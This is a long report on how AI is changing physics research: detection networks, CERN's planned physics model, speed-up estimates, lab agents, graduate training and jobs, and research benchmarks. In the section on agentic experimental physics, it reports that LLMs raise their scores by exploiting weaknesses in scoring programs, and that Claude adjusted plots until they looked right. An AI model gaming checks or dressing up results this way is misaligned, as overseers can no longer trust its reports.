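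The program flipped and shifted the training images at random, so that the network could not simply learn that clusters sit in the middle. The network divides each image into a grid and proposes boxes that might contain a cluster, each with a probability. The error that training reduced had three parts:

total error = error in detecting an object + error in the box + error in classifying it

The program went through the training images about 100 times, and the group kept the version with the lowest error on the validation images. When two boxes largely overlapped, they kept the more probable one.

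They then had to choose how high a probability should count as a detection. A high threshold misses real clusters, while a low one lets in false ones. The group measured both effects:

completeness = clusters found / clusters present

purity = 1 − (false detections / fields without a cluster)

They set the threshold at 32 per cent, where both came to 94 per cent.

The purity figure makes the network look more reliable than it is, because it measures false detections as a share of empty fields rather than of all detections. Six per cent of the 6,451 empty fields is about 390 false detections. The network would also find about 2,200 of the simulation's 2,342 clusters, so roughly 15 per cent of its detections would be false. However, every false detection was a real group of galaxies that was too light to qualify as a cluster, and nearly half of them had at least 63 per cent of the required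 mass. Astronomers can't yet measure these masses precisely enough to reliably tell such groups from clusters.

Real images are a harder test than simulated ones. According to *YOLO-CL* (2026), the abstract of a poster shown in Paris on 31 March, work was under way to adapt the network to the telescope's own survey. Kendrick Smith, a cosmologist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, warns that a network trained on one set of data may make mistakes on another. He and his collaborators therefore let a network choose which galaxy properties to measure, but do the rest of the analysis with a traditional method whose weaknesses they understand.

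In Orit Peleg's field, animal communication, AI mainly increases the scale of research. *Embracing firefly flash pattern variability with data-driven species classification* describes a network that identifies firefly species by their flashes. Software tracks each insect in recordings from ordinary cameras, and the network identifies the species with about 70 per cent accuracy. That is too unreliable for a single firefly, but across a whole swarm, many observations can make up for some of the errors, as long as the network does not keep confusing the same two species. Experts could not classify thousands of populations by hand, so without the network there would realistically be no data on most of them.

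Peleg, Mei and their colleagues still need a separate network for each kind of task. But Hilary Egan, who spoke in Schwartz's session, told APS News that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many purposes, can increasingly interpret very specific scientific data with few or no examples. Researchers might then only have to check whether a general model interprets their data correctly.

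The most specific time saving that APS News reported was Abhijit Chakraborty's cut in coding time from four or five hours to 10 or 15 minutes, a speed-up of 16 to 30 times. He compared chatbots to programming languages such as Python and C++, which did not put scientists out of work and left them responsible for the output.

### Mu2e, old data and the Genesis Mission

Mu2e, an experiment at Fermilab, looks for an extremely rare event in which a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, turns into an electron. Sarah Demers, who works on it, told Quanta Magazine that its operators must decide, among other things, how strong to make the magnetic fields, how long to leave them on, where to put the target and which systems to run. Ten options for each would give 10,000 combinations. Demers said that tuning such machines can feel "more of an art than a science", and called AI's help in exploring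 the possibilities "a godsend".

In July 2026 the US Department of Energy chose 278 projects to fund under the Genesis Mission, its AI programme. One of them will use AI to control parts of Mu2e, and Demers's group has money from it to experiment with agents. Funding so many projects shows how much the government wants AI in laboratories, but the projects had little time to produce results before the end of the year.

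Demers was particularly excited about revisiting old experiments. Reusing their data once meant reviving obsolete computers and code that nobody maintained, which was rarely worth the effort. Researchers can now have AI work from the processed data or even from surviving plots, though Demers said they must check that the data are safe to use for a new question. At ATLAS, where physicists reconstruct collisions from hundreds of millions of electronic channels, coding assistants can put data into the right format and write a first version of the software that reads them.

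Even so, she thought that theory was changing fastest and that experimentalists were "still playing" with LLMs. Demers objects to how companies use other people's writing to train LLMs and has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, so she bases her account of these tools on how her colleagues use them.

### CERN's model of collisions

CERN has the most ambitious plan to replace many specialised models with one. On 15 October it signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI company, to develop what CERN calls a Large Physics Model. At present a chain of separate algorithms turns detector signals into a list of particles. The new model would learn from billions of simulated proton collisions to do the whole conversion itself. It could also flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors.

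The project is called FLARE. Maurizio Pierini, who leads CERN's work on AI, told Duncombe that it should be about as complex as GPT-3 and involve 1 to 10 trillion tokens. The first phase covers only jets, which several smaller physics models already handle. The second would cover everything that happens in a collision. If that works, Pierini said, the model's output could be the starting point for every analysis. But he called the project "high-risk, high-gain" and said it might fail.

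A model trained on simulated collisions may also learn the simulation's mistakes, so CERN will have to test it on real data. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) notes that the partners gave no budget or timeline.

CERN has a practical reason to want such a model. It expects an upgraded collider to start up around 2030 and produce ten times as many collisions. Better software will help physicists cope with the extra data, but it won't get the upgrade running sooner.

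### The case that experiments are the bottleneck

In December 2025 more than 20 physicists, all of whom used AI in their research, discussed its effects at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. One topic was the claim that AI would "solve" physics within a few years. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) summarises two objections. The first is that physics keeps making new predictions to test, so it is never finished. The second is that progress in physics depends largely on designing, building and running big experiments, because physicists already have plenty of ideas to test.

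The second objection is strong in particle physics. Schwartz's C-parameter prediction took two weeks to produce, but a precise test needs a collider that nobody has built yet.

But some measurements have no theoretical explanation. Physicists know the masses of the electron and the muon very accurately but cannot say why the masses have those values. Astronomers have decades of evidence for dark matter without knowing what it is. A good enough idea might lead to progress on such questions with existing data, and Schwartz's example of a machine that calculates the fine-structure constant relies on this possibility. How far experiment limits physics therefore depends on the problem.

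For a single project, a simple formula gives the size of the limit. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI, and AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *f*, and the accelerated part now takes *f*/*s*. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

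speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if *s* = 10 | If *s* = 100 | If that work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An experimentalist who spends half the time on apparatus gains little from a better model. Speeding up the other half a hundredfold instead of tenfold raises the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 2.0 times. If Chakraborty spent 30 per cent of his time on coding, his 16- to 30-fold speed-up would make his work as a whole about 1.4 times faster.

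AI can make an entire project ten times faster only if it speeds up at least nine tenths of the work, however powerful the model is. Schwartz's calculation met that condition because it consisted almost entirely of algebra, code and writing. His claim of a tenfold speed-up is therefore compatible with an experimentalist's much smaller gains, and neither is a good estimate for physics as a whole.

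### Where the formula misleads

The formula can overestimate the speed-up. It leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work, which took up much of Schwartz's two weeks. If AI makes half of a project ten times faster but adds checks that take a tenth of the project's original time, the speed-up falls from 1.8 to about 1.5. The formula also assumes that tasks are done one after another. In a large collaboration, some people may write software for three years while others spend five building the detector. Finishing the software in a month would free those people for other work, but the experiment would not start any earlier.

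A more basic problem is that the formula compares two ways of doing the same project, while AI can change which projects are worth doing. Without AI, for example, nobody would have revived Demers's old data, so there is no earlier project to compare the new one with.

Black hole research is a similar case. Researchers compare data from the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, with theoretical images of the hot gas around a black hole. According to the Perimeter Institute, a program called ALINet cut the time to generate one image from a minute to milliseconds. Searching a million images would take almost two years at a minute each, but less than three hours at ten milliseconds each.

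AI can also get more information from an instrument without saving any time. The Rubin telescope's survey will last ten years however fast the analysis is, so the formula gives a speed-up of about 1. *AI sped up James Webb Space Telescope data analysis*, an article on Space.com, says the Rubin observatory cost $800 million to build and quotes a researcher who wants AI to get everything possible from such an investment. If a network finds clusters that older methods would miss, astronomers learn more from the same ten years of observing.

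The formula misses most when AI improves the experiment itself. Random noise averages out slowly, because the uncertainty falls only with the square root of the measuring time:

uncertainty = noise / √time

An experiment with half the noise therefore reaches the same precision in a quarter of the time, for example three months instead of a year. If AI halved the noise, it would shorten the part of the work that the formula treats as fixed. Reducing noise does not help with systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated sensor, which averaging cannot remove.

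### AI that designs and runs experiments

In December 2025, Thais and colleagues thought that AI was not yet producing concrete engineering improvements to important experiments, although researchers were already using machine learning to tune accelerators and help with design. *GRACE* (February 2026) presents an agent that designs particle physics experiments by simulating a design, examining the result and revising it. The paper calls this a preliminary step.

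By October there was stronger evidence from smaller experiments. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes six projects at the University of Maryland. The researchers often had the agent work in a closed loop, in which it proposed a solution, a program scored it, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. They kept the scoring program fixed because LLMs tend to raise their score by exploiting weaknesses in the program, much as Claude adjusted Schwartz's plots until they looked right. They also recommend having separate agents check each result without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

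One agent turned a published idea for a waveguide, a component that guides microwaves, into a design that was ready to manufacture and suited the group's equipment. Another found a sequence of control pulses that performed more than ten times better than published ones, though only in simulation. A third worked out the magnetisation of each of 2,178 tiny magnetic islands from images too blurred to show each island clearly. The group believes nobody had done this before with such images.

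The agents also worked on real equipment. One calibrated a spectrometer that uses defects in diamond to detect the magnetic signals of hydrogen nuclei, reaching a precision of about one hertz. This kind of adjustment can take an experimentalist a long time.

These were the group's own projects, and the paper gives no overall speed-up because the group left a precise measurement of the method's benefits for later. The paper explains why people still had to direct the work. A mathematician's agent can send a proof to a checker, but a model of an apparatus is an approximation, and only measurements and judgement can show whether it is good enough. An agent may also not know about a quirk of the equipment that everyone in the laboratory takes for granted. Agents often cannot tell which changes to an apparatus are reasonable, so Reed and colleagues advise users to set limits on those changes in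 advance.

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, measured the time saved by connecting an LLM agent to the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator in Berkeley, California, that produces intense light for experiments. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the agent plans it, retrieves past data, finds the right controls among the machine's many channels, writes the scripts, runs them within the operators' safety limits and analyses the results. In one representative task, preparation took about a hundredth of the time an expert would have needed to write the scripts by hand.

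That factor is *s* for the preparation only. If an expert needed four hours to prepare and the machine then ran for eight, the whole job would be only about 1.5 times faster. The saving could still matter a great deal to a scientist who does not know the control system and would otherwise wait for an expert.

### Hands-on work and robots

Schwartz expects hands-on laboratory work to remain human. The Maryland and Berkeley results are compatible with this, because in both cases the AI operated equipment through software after people had built it and connected it to a computer. Malachi Schram's prediction in Denver that agents would run the instruments has therefore partly come true, but neither system used a robot that could align a mirror, track down a vacuum leak or replace a broken cable.

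Robots already handle samples in some chemistry and materials laboratories, where they can repeat the same few steps many times. Physics apparatus is often one of a kind, and much of the work is finding out why it does not behave as planned. A robot would need to cope with cramped, fragile and unfamiliar equipment, with few earlier examples to train it on. For this kind of work, Schwartz's expectation looks reasonable for the next few years. It is less certain to hold in the long run because it depends on how fast robotics progresses, and better LLMs could speed that up by writing the software that controls the robots.

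AI is also taking over some hands-on work without robots. Calibrating a spectrometer and tuning an accelerator used to depend on people with a feel for the machine, and agents can now do some of both. The hands-on work left for people is mostly building, repairing and modifying the equipment. In a large experiment that can still take years, and it belongs to the 1 − *f* in the formula, the part that AI does not speed up.

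## April to December 2026: what to teach graduate students, and who will be employed

When a professor gives a second-year student a guided project, the professor gets a paper and the student learns how to do research. If an LLM can write the paper, the professor no longer needs the student, who still needs the project to learn. Writing about his own experiment, Schwartz called routine work such as fitting curves to simulated data "one of the main mechanisms by which grad students learn", and said that handing it to Claude was "a welcome relief".

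Others had put it more harshly. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol 2026) describes a talk at New York University in September 2025. The guest speaker told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needed graduate students any more. As he talked, an agent called Denario generated whole papers on the screen behind him. Right after the talk, Matthew Daunt, a seventh-year student, told David Hogg, an astrophysicist at the university, "I'm not cattle." Daunt thought even the best of the papers were not very useful.

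The incident prompted Hogg to write an essay, *Why do we do astrophysics?*, posted in February 2026. He argued that students are an end in themselves, not only a means of getting results. About 100 people emailed him within a few days, many to thank him and some to disagree. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, cares more about the answers. She told Sokol that holding back better tools so that people can feel they discovered something is "very narcissistic, in a way". Hogg's position is easier to hold in astrophysics than in medical physics, where a faster result might save lives.

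### Theory as a kind of music theory

Schwartz admitted he had no great answer for graduate students. He advised all of them to get to know the models, including their weaknesses, and not to give up on them after one made-up answer. He recommended experimental work to those who wanted a career in science, because no amount of computing can reveal what is inside a human cell. He added that AI would probably direct the experimentalists' work.

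This advice suits some experimental fields better than others. In Wolchover (2026), *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, the particle physicist Adam Falkowski says experimental particle physics is dying. He has watched talented postdocs leave for other fields or for data science because any reward is so distant. The muon collider that many US physicists want would take about 30 years to develop and build. A student who followed Schwartz's advice would have better prospects in a field where one group can build its own apparatus.

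Schwartz thought that in about ten years AI would outperform people in every domain. Theoretical physics might then survive as an academic subject for people who enjoy thinking in a certain way, as music theory and French literature do. He found it ironic that the humanities might be all that survives after the sciences had spent 30 years displacing them.

In *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, Natelson answered that university research educates people as well as answering questions, and that the world still needs to train experts. In the comments, he said he thought Schwartz's argument implied that experts would soon no longer need to check the AI's work, and that theoretical physics would become a specialist hobby that people learn from AI tools. Natelson was not ready to believe this would happen any time soon. An anonymous commenter accused Schwartz of treating students as a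 machine for producing papers. That is unfair, because Schwartz's essay describes guided projects as a chance for students to learn techniques, make mistakes safely and gain confidence.

Schwartz and Natelson disagree mostly about timing. A student who started a doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish between 2031 and 2033. According to Schwartz's forecast in Denver, machines will have overtaken people by about 2031. The ten-year forecast in his essay would give the student a few more years of useful work. Either way, the student has to choose a field long before anyone knows which forecast is right.

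The comparison with music theory also leaves open how many people could make a living from physics. Universities employ music theorists partly to teach performers and composers, and they would probably still want physicists to teach engineers. But governments pay for far more research in physics than in music theory, largely because they expect useful results. If machines produced those results, physics could survive with far fewer research posts.

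### What students learn from routine work

*The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (Karamanis, 2026) gives the fullest argument for making students do the work themselves. Karamanis, a cosmology postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines two first-year students, Alice and Bob, with similar projects. Alice reads the papers, gets stuck, writes bad code and fixes it. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, debug the code and write the text. After a year each has one sound, unremarkable paper, and their supervisor can't tell the difference. But Alice can now follow an unfamiliar argument and sense when a plot is wrong, while Bob, without the agent, could do no more than when he started.

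Karamanis reads Schwartz's experiment in the same way. Schwartz caught Claude's errors because he had spent decades doing similar calculations by hand, the kind of work Claude was now doing for him. If Bob had supervised Claude, the paper would have been wrong and neither of them would have caught the errors.

People often reply that better models will stop making such errors. Karamanis answers that better models will still need a supervisor who knows what the result should look like, and will only extend the range of problems that supervisor can tackle. This is true as long as checking takes expert judgement. When a computer can check the whole answer, as with a proof in Lean, Bob's ignorance would do less harm, but few physics projects can be checked that way today. If models could reliably check their own physics, the practical case for training Alice would weaken, but Hogg's moral case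 would remain.

It is also unclear how much routine work a student needs. Karamanis thinks nobody can tell in advance which parts are useful, because a student may realise only years later which afternoon of debugging taught something important. Demers is more willing to drop some skills. She told Quanta Magazine that some US doctoral programmes once required students to read German, because important papers were in German, and that physicists don't yet know which of today's skills will also become unnecessary. A new undergraduate in her group might once have taken five months to make a first meaningful plot. With AI, students could start on real data sooner and spend more of their training on which questions are interesting and how to answer them.

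But Demers thinks it is dangerous for junior researchers to use an LLM as a "thought partner", as some of her senior colleagues do, because the user has to know enough to notice when the conversation is going wrong. She also remembers feeling humiliated as a graduate student when she had to ask people how things worked, but she learned from the good conversations that followed. Students who avoid that embarrassment by asking a chatbot also miss those conversations.

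One commenter on Natelson's blog, who has worked in several fields from condensed matter to radiation biology, said that it took more than a decade to start making solid contributions across them, and that LLMs could have shortened this. The commenter was already a trained physicist for most of that time. This fits Karamanis's research group, where people use agents successfully because they learned to do the work first.

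Experiments suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on the kind of help it gives. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students with no chatbot, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared. In an introductory physics course at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an active-learning class taught by experienced instructors with an AI tutor they had designed to lead students through problems step by step. Students learned more from the tutor, and in less time.

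The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot resemble Bob because their practice results looked good even though they had learned less. But both experiments used short exercises with known answers, and neither followed anyone through a year of research. The experiments support limiting what AI does for a beginner more than they support banning it.

Bob also has good reasons for what he does. Karamanis points out that academic employers reward the number of papers, so a student who can produce three instead of one will be tempted to do so. Advice to value understanding won't remove that temptation while the competition for jobs stays the same. Employers could test for understanding directly, for example by asking candidates to derive a result from their own paper at a blackboard, which Bob could not do.

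### The Harvard panel

On 16 April, Schwartz and three other scientists discussed these questions before an overflow crowd at Harvard's Science Center. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoctoral fellow at the Center for Astrophysics, was the most worried about education. According to Pattison, he said universities risked "teaching a generation to never learn how to think", because young people have less reason to learn the basics of a subject when AI can do so much of it. He told Sokol that science could disappear in 50 years if young scientists never built their own skills.

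Córdova Rosado was also an enthusiastic user. He had Claude combine the best textbooks on general relativity into a new one, with problems and figures, in about two hours, and was checking it for errors. He could check it because he already knew the subject, whereas a beginner could learn from such a book but would not be able to check it.

Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician whose team uses coding agents for problems such as forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions, expected standards to rise. Students would no longer earn a doctorate for a dull project that a machine could do faster, and would have to take on questions that matter. Many students would welcome this, but they now learn to approach such questions by doing easier ones first, and Brenner's prediction does not include a way for them to skip that stage.

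One solution would be to keep the guided project as an exercise, even if an LLM could do it in an afternoon. Physics students already measure the acceleration due to gravity in teaching laboratories, although everyone knows the answer. But a second-year project takes about a year, and supervisors often pay for it from research grants, which are supposed to produce new results. Universities would have to fund it as teaching instead.

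Douglas Finkbeiner, the astronomer on leave at Anthropic, was the most optimistic about jobs. In his experience, every answer raises three more questions. He thought human curiosity might have no limit, so science could need more people. His employer sells the tools, so he has an interest in this view, but faster tools have often led researchers to attempt more. But more questions create jobs only if somebody pays people to work on them. If a model could provide the same answers for less money, a funder might buy more answers without hiring anyone.

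### The Kavli Institute's account of a doctorate

The physicists who met at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics on 11 December 2025 had already asked what a doctorate is for when Schwartz began his experiment. Savannah Thais of Hunter College in New York led the discussion, and Koji Hashimoto of Kyoto University wrote the first draft of the summary, which came out in May 2026. The participants came from several continents, and the nine who agreed to be named include researchers from London, Hamburg, Wisconsin and Canada. They all used AI themselves, so they had experience with the technology they doubted.

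Thais and colleagues argue that people begin a doctorate because they want to understand the world with their own minds, and that an AI's analysis, however fast, does not give them that understanding. They conclude that it is sometimes better to do by hand what a machine could do. According to the summary, however, some students feel threatened and may see little point in retracing what AI has already "understood".

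The group also gave reasons that matter to other people. A doctorate turns students into independent researchers, and without new researchers physics might collapse. It also teaches students to model many kinds of complicated systems, including AI, which helps explain why AI companies hire so many physicists. The training matters outside physics because, as Karamanis notes, most students leave academia within a few years of finishing.

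Doctoral students usually receive a salary, and the group accepted that society expects something in return. Personal understanding is a good reason to study physics but a weaker reason for taxpayers to fund it. The argument about transferable skills justifies public funding better, but it also depends on what AI can do. If models learn to analyse complicated systems as well as physicists do, employers outside universities will have less reason to pay for that skill.

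The group also disputed the claim that AI would soon "solve" physics, saying that a complete solution would be about as hard as collecting all the data in the universe because physics never runs out of predictions to test. AI might take over parts of the work without solving physics, just as the pocket calculator did not solve mathematics.

They supported this with the historian Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which solves puzzles within an accepted theory, and the rarer work that overturns one. They thought AI might greatly speed up normal science but could not yet replace the shared curiosity that leads physicists to something new.

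This is a good answer to the claim that physics will end, but it is less reassuring about employment, because a subject can survive without employing many people. Most physicists spend most of their time on normal science, as do nearly all second-year students. If AI took over that work, what remained might be the most interesting part of physics and still support only a few careers.

### Kaplan's prediction

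Jared Kaplan made the boldest prediction about jobs. He was a theoretical physicist before he co-founded Anthropic, and he worked with Nima Arkani-Hamed as a graduate student at Harvard. In Wolchover's January 2026 column, he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists in two or three years. He expected it to write papers as good as those of Arkani-Hamed or Edward Witten, one of the most influential living theorists, with little human help. He saw little point in planning colliders ten years ahead, since he expected AI to be building them by then. He had been less confident in June 2024, when he wrote in the abstract of his talk to CERN, *Human Level AI by 2030?* (Kaplan 2024), that AI could plausibly be better than people at theoretical physics by the end of the decade.

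Cari Cesarotti, a postdoctoral fellow at CERN, doubted this. She told Wolchover that chatbots make mistakes and that students rely on them too much, so AI "is making people worse at physics". She had not yet found a permanent job, but that was because particle physics has been shrinking since the Large Hadron Collider failed to find the new particles many theorists expected. Falkowski had predicted in 2012 that the number of jobs would steadily fall.

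4gravitons argued that even if Kaplan was right about the technology, and AI could write papers that physicists liked and trusted as much as Witten's, universities would not automatically cut positions. They budget separately for salaries and equipment, and they fill positions according to what their current researchers find promising. They also want people who can win grants, and an AI can't apply for one. 4gravitons suggested that studying with someone as brilliant and charismatic as Arkani-Hamed may have given Kaplan a distorted picture of academia, in which universities simply hire whoever does the best research. In theoretical physics, people rarely agree on which research is best.

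The post describes other ways theorists could lose their place. Politicians or administrators who already want to cut funding might use AI as an excuse, long before the models are good enough to replace theorists. Physicists might hand most of their own work to AI, at a different pace in each subfield. Wealthy enthusiasts could fund AI systems that fill a popular topic with good papers until nobody else has anything to add. The blogger had done writing work for one such enthusiast, whose foundation was trying to build an "AI physicist".

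This reply applies best to professors with permanent posts. Students and postdocs are more exposed, because professors often pay them from grants and decide every year or two whether to hire another. A professor who found Claude more useful than a new postdoc could leave a position unfilled, without any university deciding to replace physicists. But many US graduate students are paid to teach undergraduates, and a model that writes papers does not replace them in that work.

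### Admissions since 2025

US physics departments that grant doctorates enrolled 270 fewer first-year graduate students in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, according to Mulvey and Owens (2026) in *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions*. This 8 per cent drop was the largest since 1994, apart from the pandemic year of 2020. Domestic enrolment fell by 5 per cent and international enrolment by 11 per cent. Feder (2026), in *Young scientists in US reconsider their future*, reports that a first analysis for autumn 2026 suggests a further drop of 13 to 18 per cent. Together, the two drops would leave the intake 20 to 25 per cent below its 2024 level.

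The timing is wrong for AI to be the cause in 2025. Departments had made most of their offers for that autumn by the spring, and Schwartz estimates that models reached the level of a first-year student only in August and a second-year student in December.

The American Institute of Physics's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the departments had planned a smaller intake for 2025. Over half of these cited lost or uncertain federal funding, and about 40 per cent cited limits set by their university. About a quarter gave other reasons, which could in principle include AI. More than half of all the departments had at least one student who accepted an offer and then did not enrol. For students from abroad, the main reason was difficulty in getting a visa.

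NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from the US government's science statistics agency, reports that the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9 per cent in 2025. The fall in physics was slightly smaller. If LLMs had been shrinking theory groups, enrolment in physics should have fallen more than in fields that depend more on laboratories and patients.

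AI could have had more influence on the 2026 intake, since departments were making those offers while Schwartz's paper was attracting attention. But according to Feder, the decline in both years was mostly due to fewer international students. More than 60 per cent of the 81 departments in Mulvey and Owens's survey received fewer international applications than the year before, and 55 per cent made fewer offers to international students. About half of the departments saw little change in applications from US students, and the rest were evenly split between rises and falls. Offers to US students showed no clear trend.

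Visa rules and funding explain the pattern much better than AI does. Fear that AI would make a physics career pointless would deter American students about as much as foreign ones, and a professor who preferred Claude to students would have no reason to turn away only the foreign ones. The department heads commented mainly on visas and funding, and AI was not among the main themes that Mulvey and Owens identified. One department expected its teaching budget to fall by 10 per cent and planned to shrink its graduate programme by the same amount.

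AI could still have had a small effect that these figures don't show. They do not separate theorists from experimentalists, and a fall in theory alone would be the clearest sign of such an effect. They also do not cover the hiring of postdocs and professors, where Kaplan's prediction would probably show up first.

Some of physics' other troubles are older than LLMs. *Physics departments face widespread closures* (Venzon, 2026) reports that more than 100 US colleges and universities have stopped offering a physics degree since 2008. Others have more to do with recent policy. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of foreign physicists who earned a US doctorate in 2024–25 had left the country by the following winter, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. The survey did not cover their reasons for leaving, but Mulvey is certain that changes to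 funding and visas played a part.

*Smaller share of physics grads enter workforce* (Feder, 2026) reports that 44 per cent of newly employed physics bachelor's graduates from the classes of 2024 and 2025 used AI tools at work. Their most common uses were learning new or complex concepts, automating repetitive tasks, and writing or fixing code. This supports Schwartz's advice to learn the tools, though it does not show whether AI created or removed any of the jobs. The share of graduates who went straight into the workforce fell by 9 percentage points, while more went on to graduate study. If some of them chose graduate study because they could not find a job, the increase may hide a loss of interest in physics research among other graduates.

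The effects of AI and funding will be harder to separate in 2027. *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation expects to award far fewer graduate fellowships that year. A doctoral student can cost a research grant tens of thousands of dollars a year, and even heavy use of an LLM may cost much less. A professor whose grant shrinks may therefore keep the LLM and take on one fewer student. The department would record this as a funding cut, although without AI the professor might have given up something else to keep the student.

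## Autumn 2026: AI tested on unpublished research problems

A professor choosing between a student and an LLM needs to know what the LLM can do without an expert correcting it. Schwartz's experiment could not show this, because he corrected Claude throughout. In October and November 2026, three groups published benchmarks in which AI agents had to work on research problems on their own. The best agents solved nearly every problem in TheoPhysEval but failed most of the tasks in FrontierPhysics. OpenProblemBench consists of previously unsolved problems, and the best agent solved about one in seven.

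### Fifty private calculations

Around May 2026 Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected. Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems to turn the experiment into a benchmark, according to Kagan-Kans.

To keep models from recalling the answers, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) required each problem to relate to current research and to have an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some contributors used results from their notes. More often, they changed something in a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one.

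The resulting 50 problems come from 11 areas, including fluids, particle physics and black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day, but a specialist in a neighbouring field would need much longer. None is a famous open question. The authors call them "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a new case. Supervisors often give similar exercises to students starting research. The authors asked the experts for the hardest problems they could think of, but kept the ones that AI could solve because they wanted a fair sample of such work.

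### Two of the problems

One of the easier problems is about microbes. Their population *X* grows towards a limit, while random changes in the environment push it up and down:

d*X* = *X*[1 − (*X*/*K*)^θ] d*t* + √σ *X* d*W*

*K* sets the limit, σ is the strength of the randomness, d*W* is a random step, and θ controls how growth slows near the limit. The problem compares θ = 1 with θ = 2, with *K* and σ chosen so that both populations have a mean and variance of 1. The task is to find how much larger the sample volume *V* must be for θ = 2 than for θ = 1 to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one cell.

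The first step is to find how often the population has each size *x* in the long run:

*p*(*x*) ∝ *x*^(2/σ − 2) exp[−(2/σθ)(*x*/*K*)^θ]

For θ = 1, a mean and variance of 1 require σ = 1, and *p*(*x*) is e⁻ˣ. The chance of an empty sample is the average of e^(−*Vx*), which is 1/(1 + *V*). This equals 5 per cent when *V* is 19. For θ = 2, the same conditions give σ ≈ 1.26. The population then spends more time close to zero, and the chance of an empty sample falls only as about 0.57/*V*^0.59, so *V* has to be about 61 to reach 5 per cent. The ratio of the two *V* values is 3.2. The number would be hard to guess, but a program can check it instantly. All five agents in the study solved the problem.

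Only two of the five solved a harder problem about black holes. Quantum theory implies that a black hole slowly gives off radiation. At first the radiation becomes more and more entangled with the black hole, and physicists measure this by an entropy. If quantum mechanics is right, the entropy cannot rise for ever, and the Page time is the moment when it stops rising. In some theories of gravity, the entropy *S* is proportional to the area of the smallest surface that satisfies certain conditions. The problem has two candidates. One surface passes through the black hole's horizon, and its area *A*₁ grows with time. The other ends on a brane, which is an edge of the space, and its area *A*₂ stays constant. The entropy is therefore

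*S*(*t*) = min[*A*₁(*t*), *A*₂] / 4*G*

where *G* is the strength of gravity. The Page time is the time at which *A*₁ has grown to equal *A*₂.

The prompt is two sentences long and assumes that the reader knows all this. A physicist would probably start by finding a 2020 paper that Raju had co-written about a similar black hole in five dimensions. They would then adapt its equations to the four dimensions in the problem. No exact formula solves them, and they break down at the end points, so the physicist has to use an approximation there. A computer then tries different starting values until the solution also fits at the other end. Raju needed about a day, although he had done the original calculation himself.

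GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved it. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used the formulas from the 2020 paper without adapting them to four dimensions. Without internet access, both models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash calculated the lengths of lines instead of the areas of surfaces, which is correct only in three dimensions. Claude had made the same kind of mistake in Schwartz's project.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached 49 out of 50

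Each agent received one prompt per problem and no hints. It could write and run programs and, in the main test, search the web. Most problems had a time limit of eight hours. Answers had to be numbers even when the natural answer was a formula, because the same formula can be written in many ways and a program compares numbers more reliably.

In September, Raju told a colloquium that leading models could solve about 60 per cent of the problems. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90 per cent. The team gave Astra the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked it to find its own mistakes. It instead identified mistakes in the human solutions. The experts checked and confirmed this, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50. The full run cost $116, or about $2.40 per correct answer.

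If "nearly 90 per cent" means 44 or 45 problems, four or five of the experts' answers were wrong. These answers had not gone through the checks that come with publication, but the experts knew others would use them to mark a test. On this type of problem, Astra was more accurate than the experts who set the problems.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems. In one of its errors, it used starting values from a published paper instead of those in the prompt. The authors ran each agent only once, so a difference of two or three problems may be due to chance. Some contributors had used AI to work out their solutions, and the authors cannot rule out that a few answers leaked. One of the two coordinators, Praneeth Netrapalli, works at Google DeepMind, but its model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came third with 34.

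Removing web access made little difference. Astra dropped to 46 solved problems, and Opus still solved 46. One problem uses notation that no human could follow without its source paper, yet both models solved it offline. The authors conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The models could not recite answers to unpublished problems, but they could still recall the methods. Human experts also recall methods, though each knows only a few fields well.

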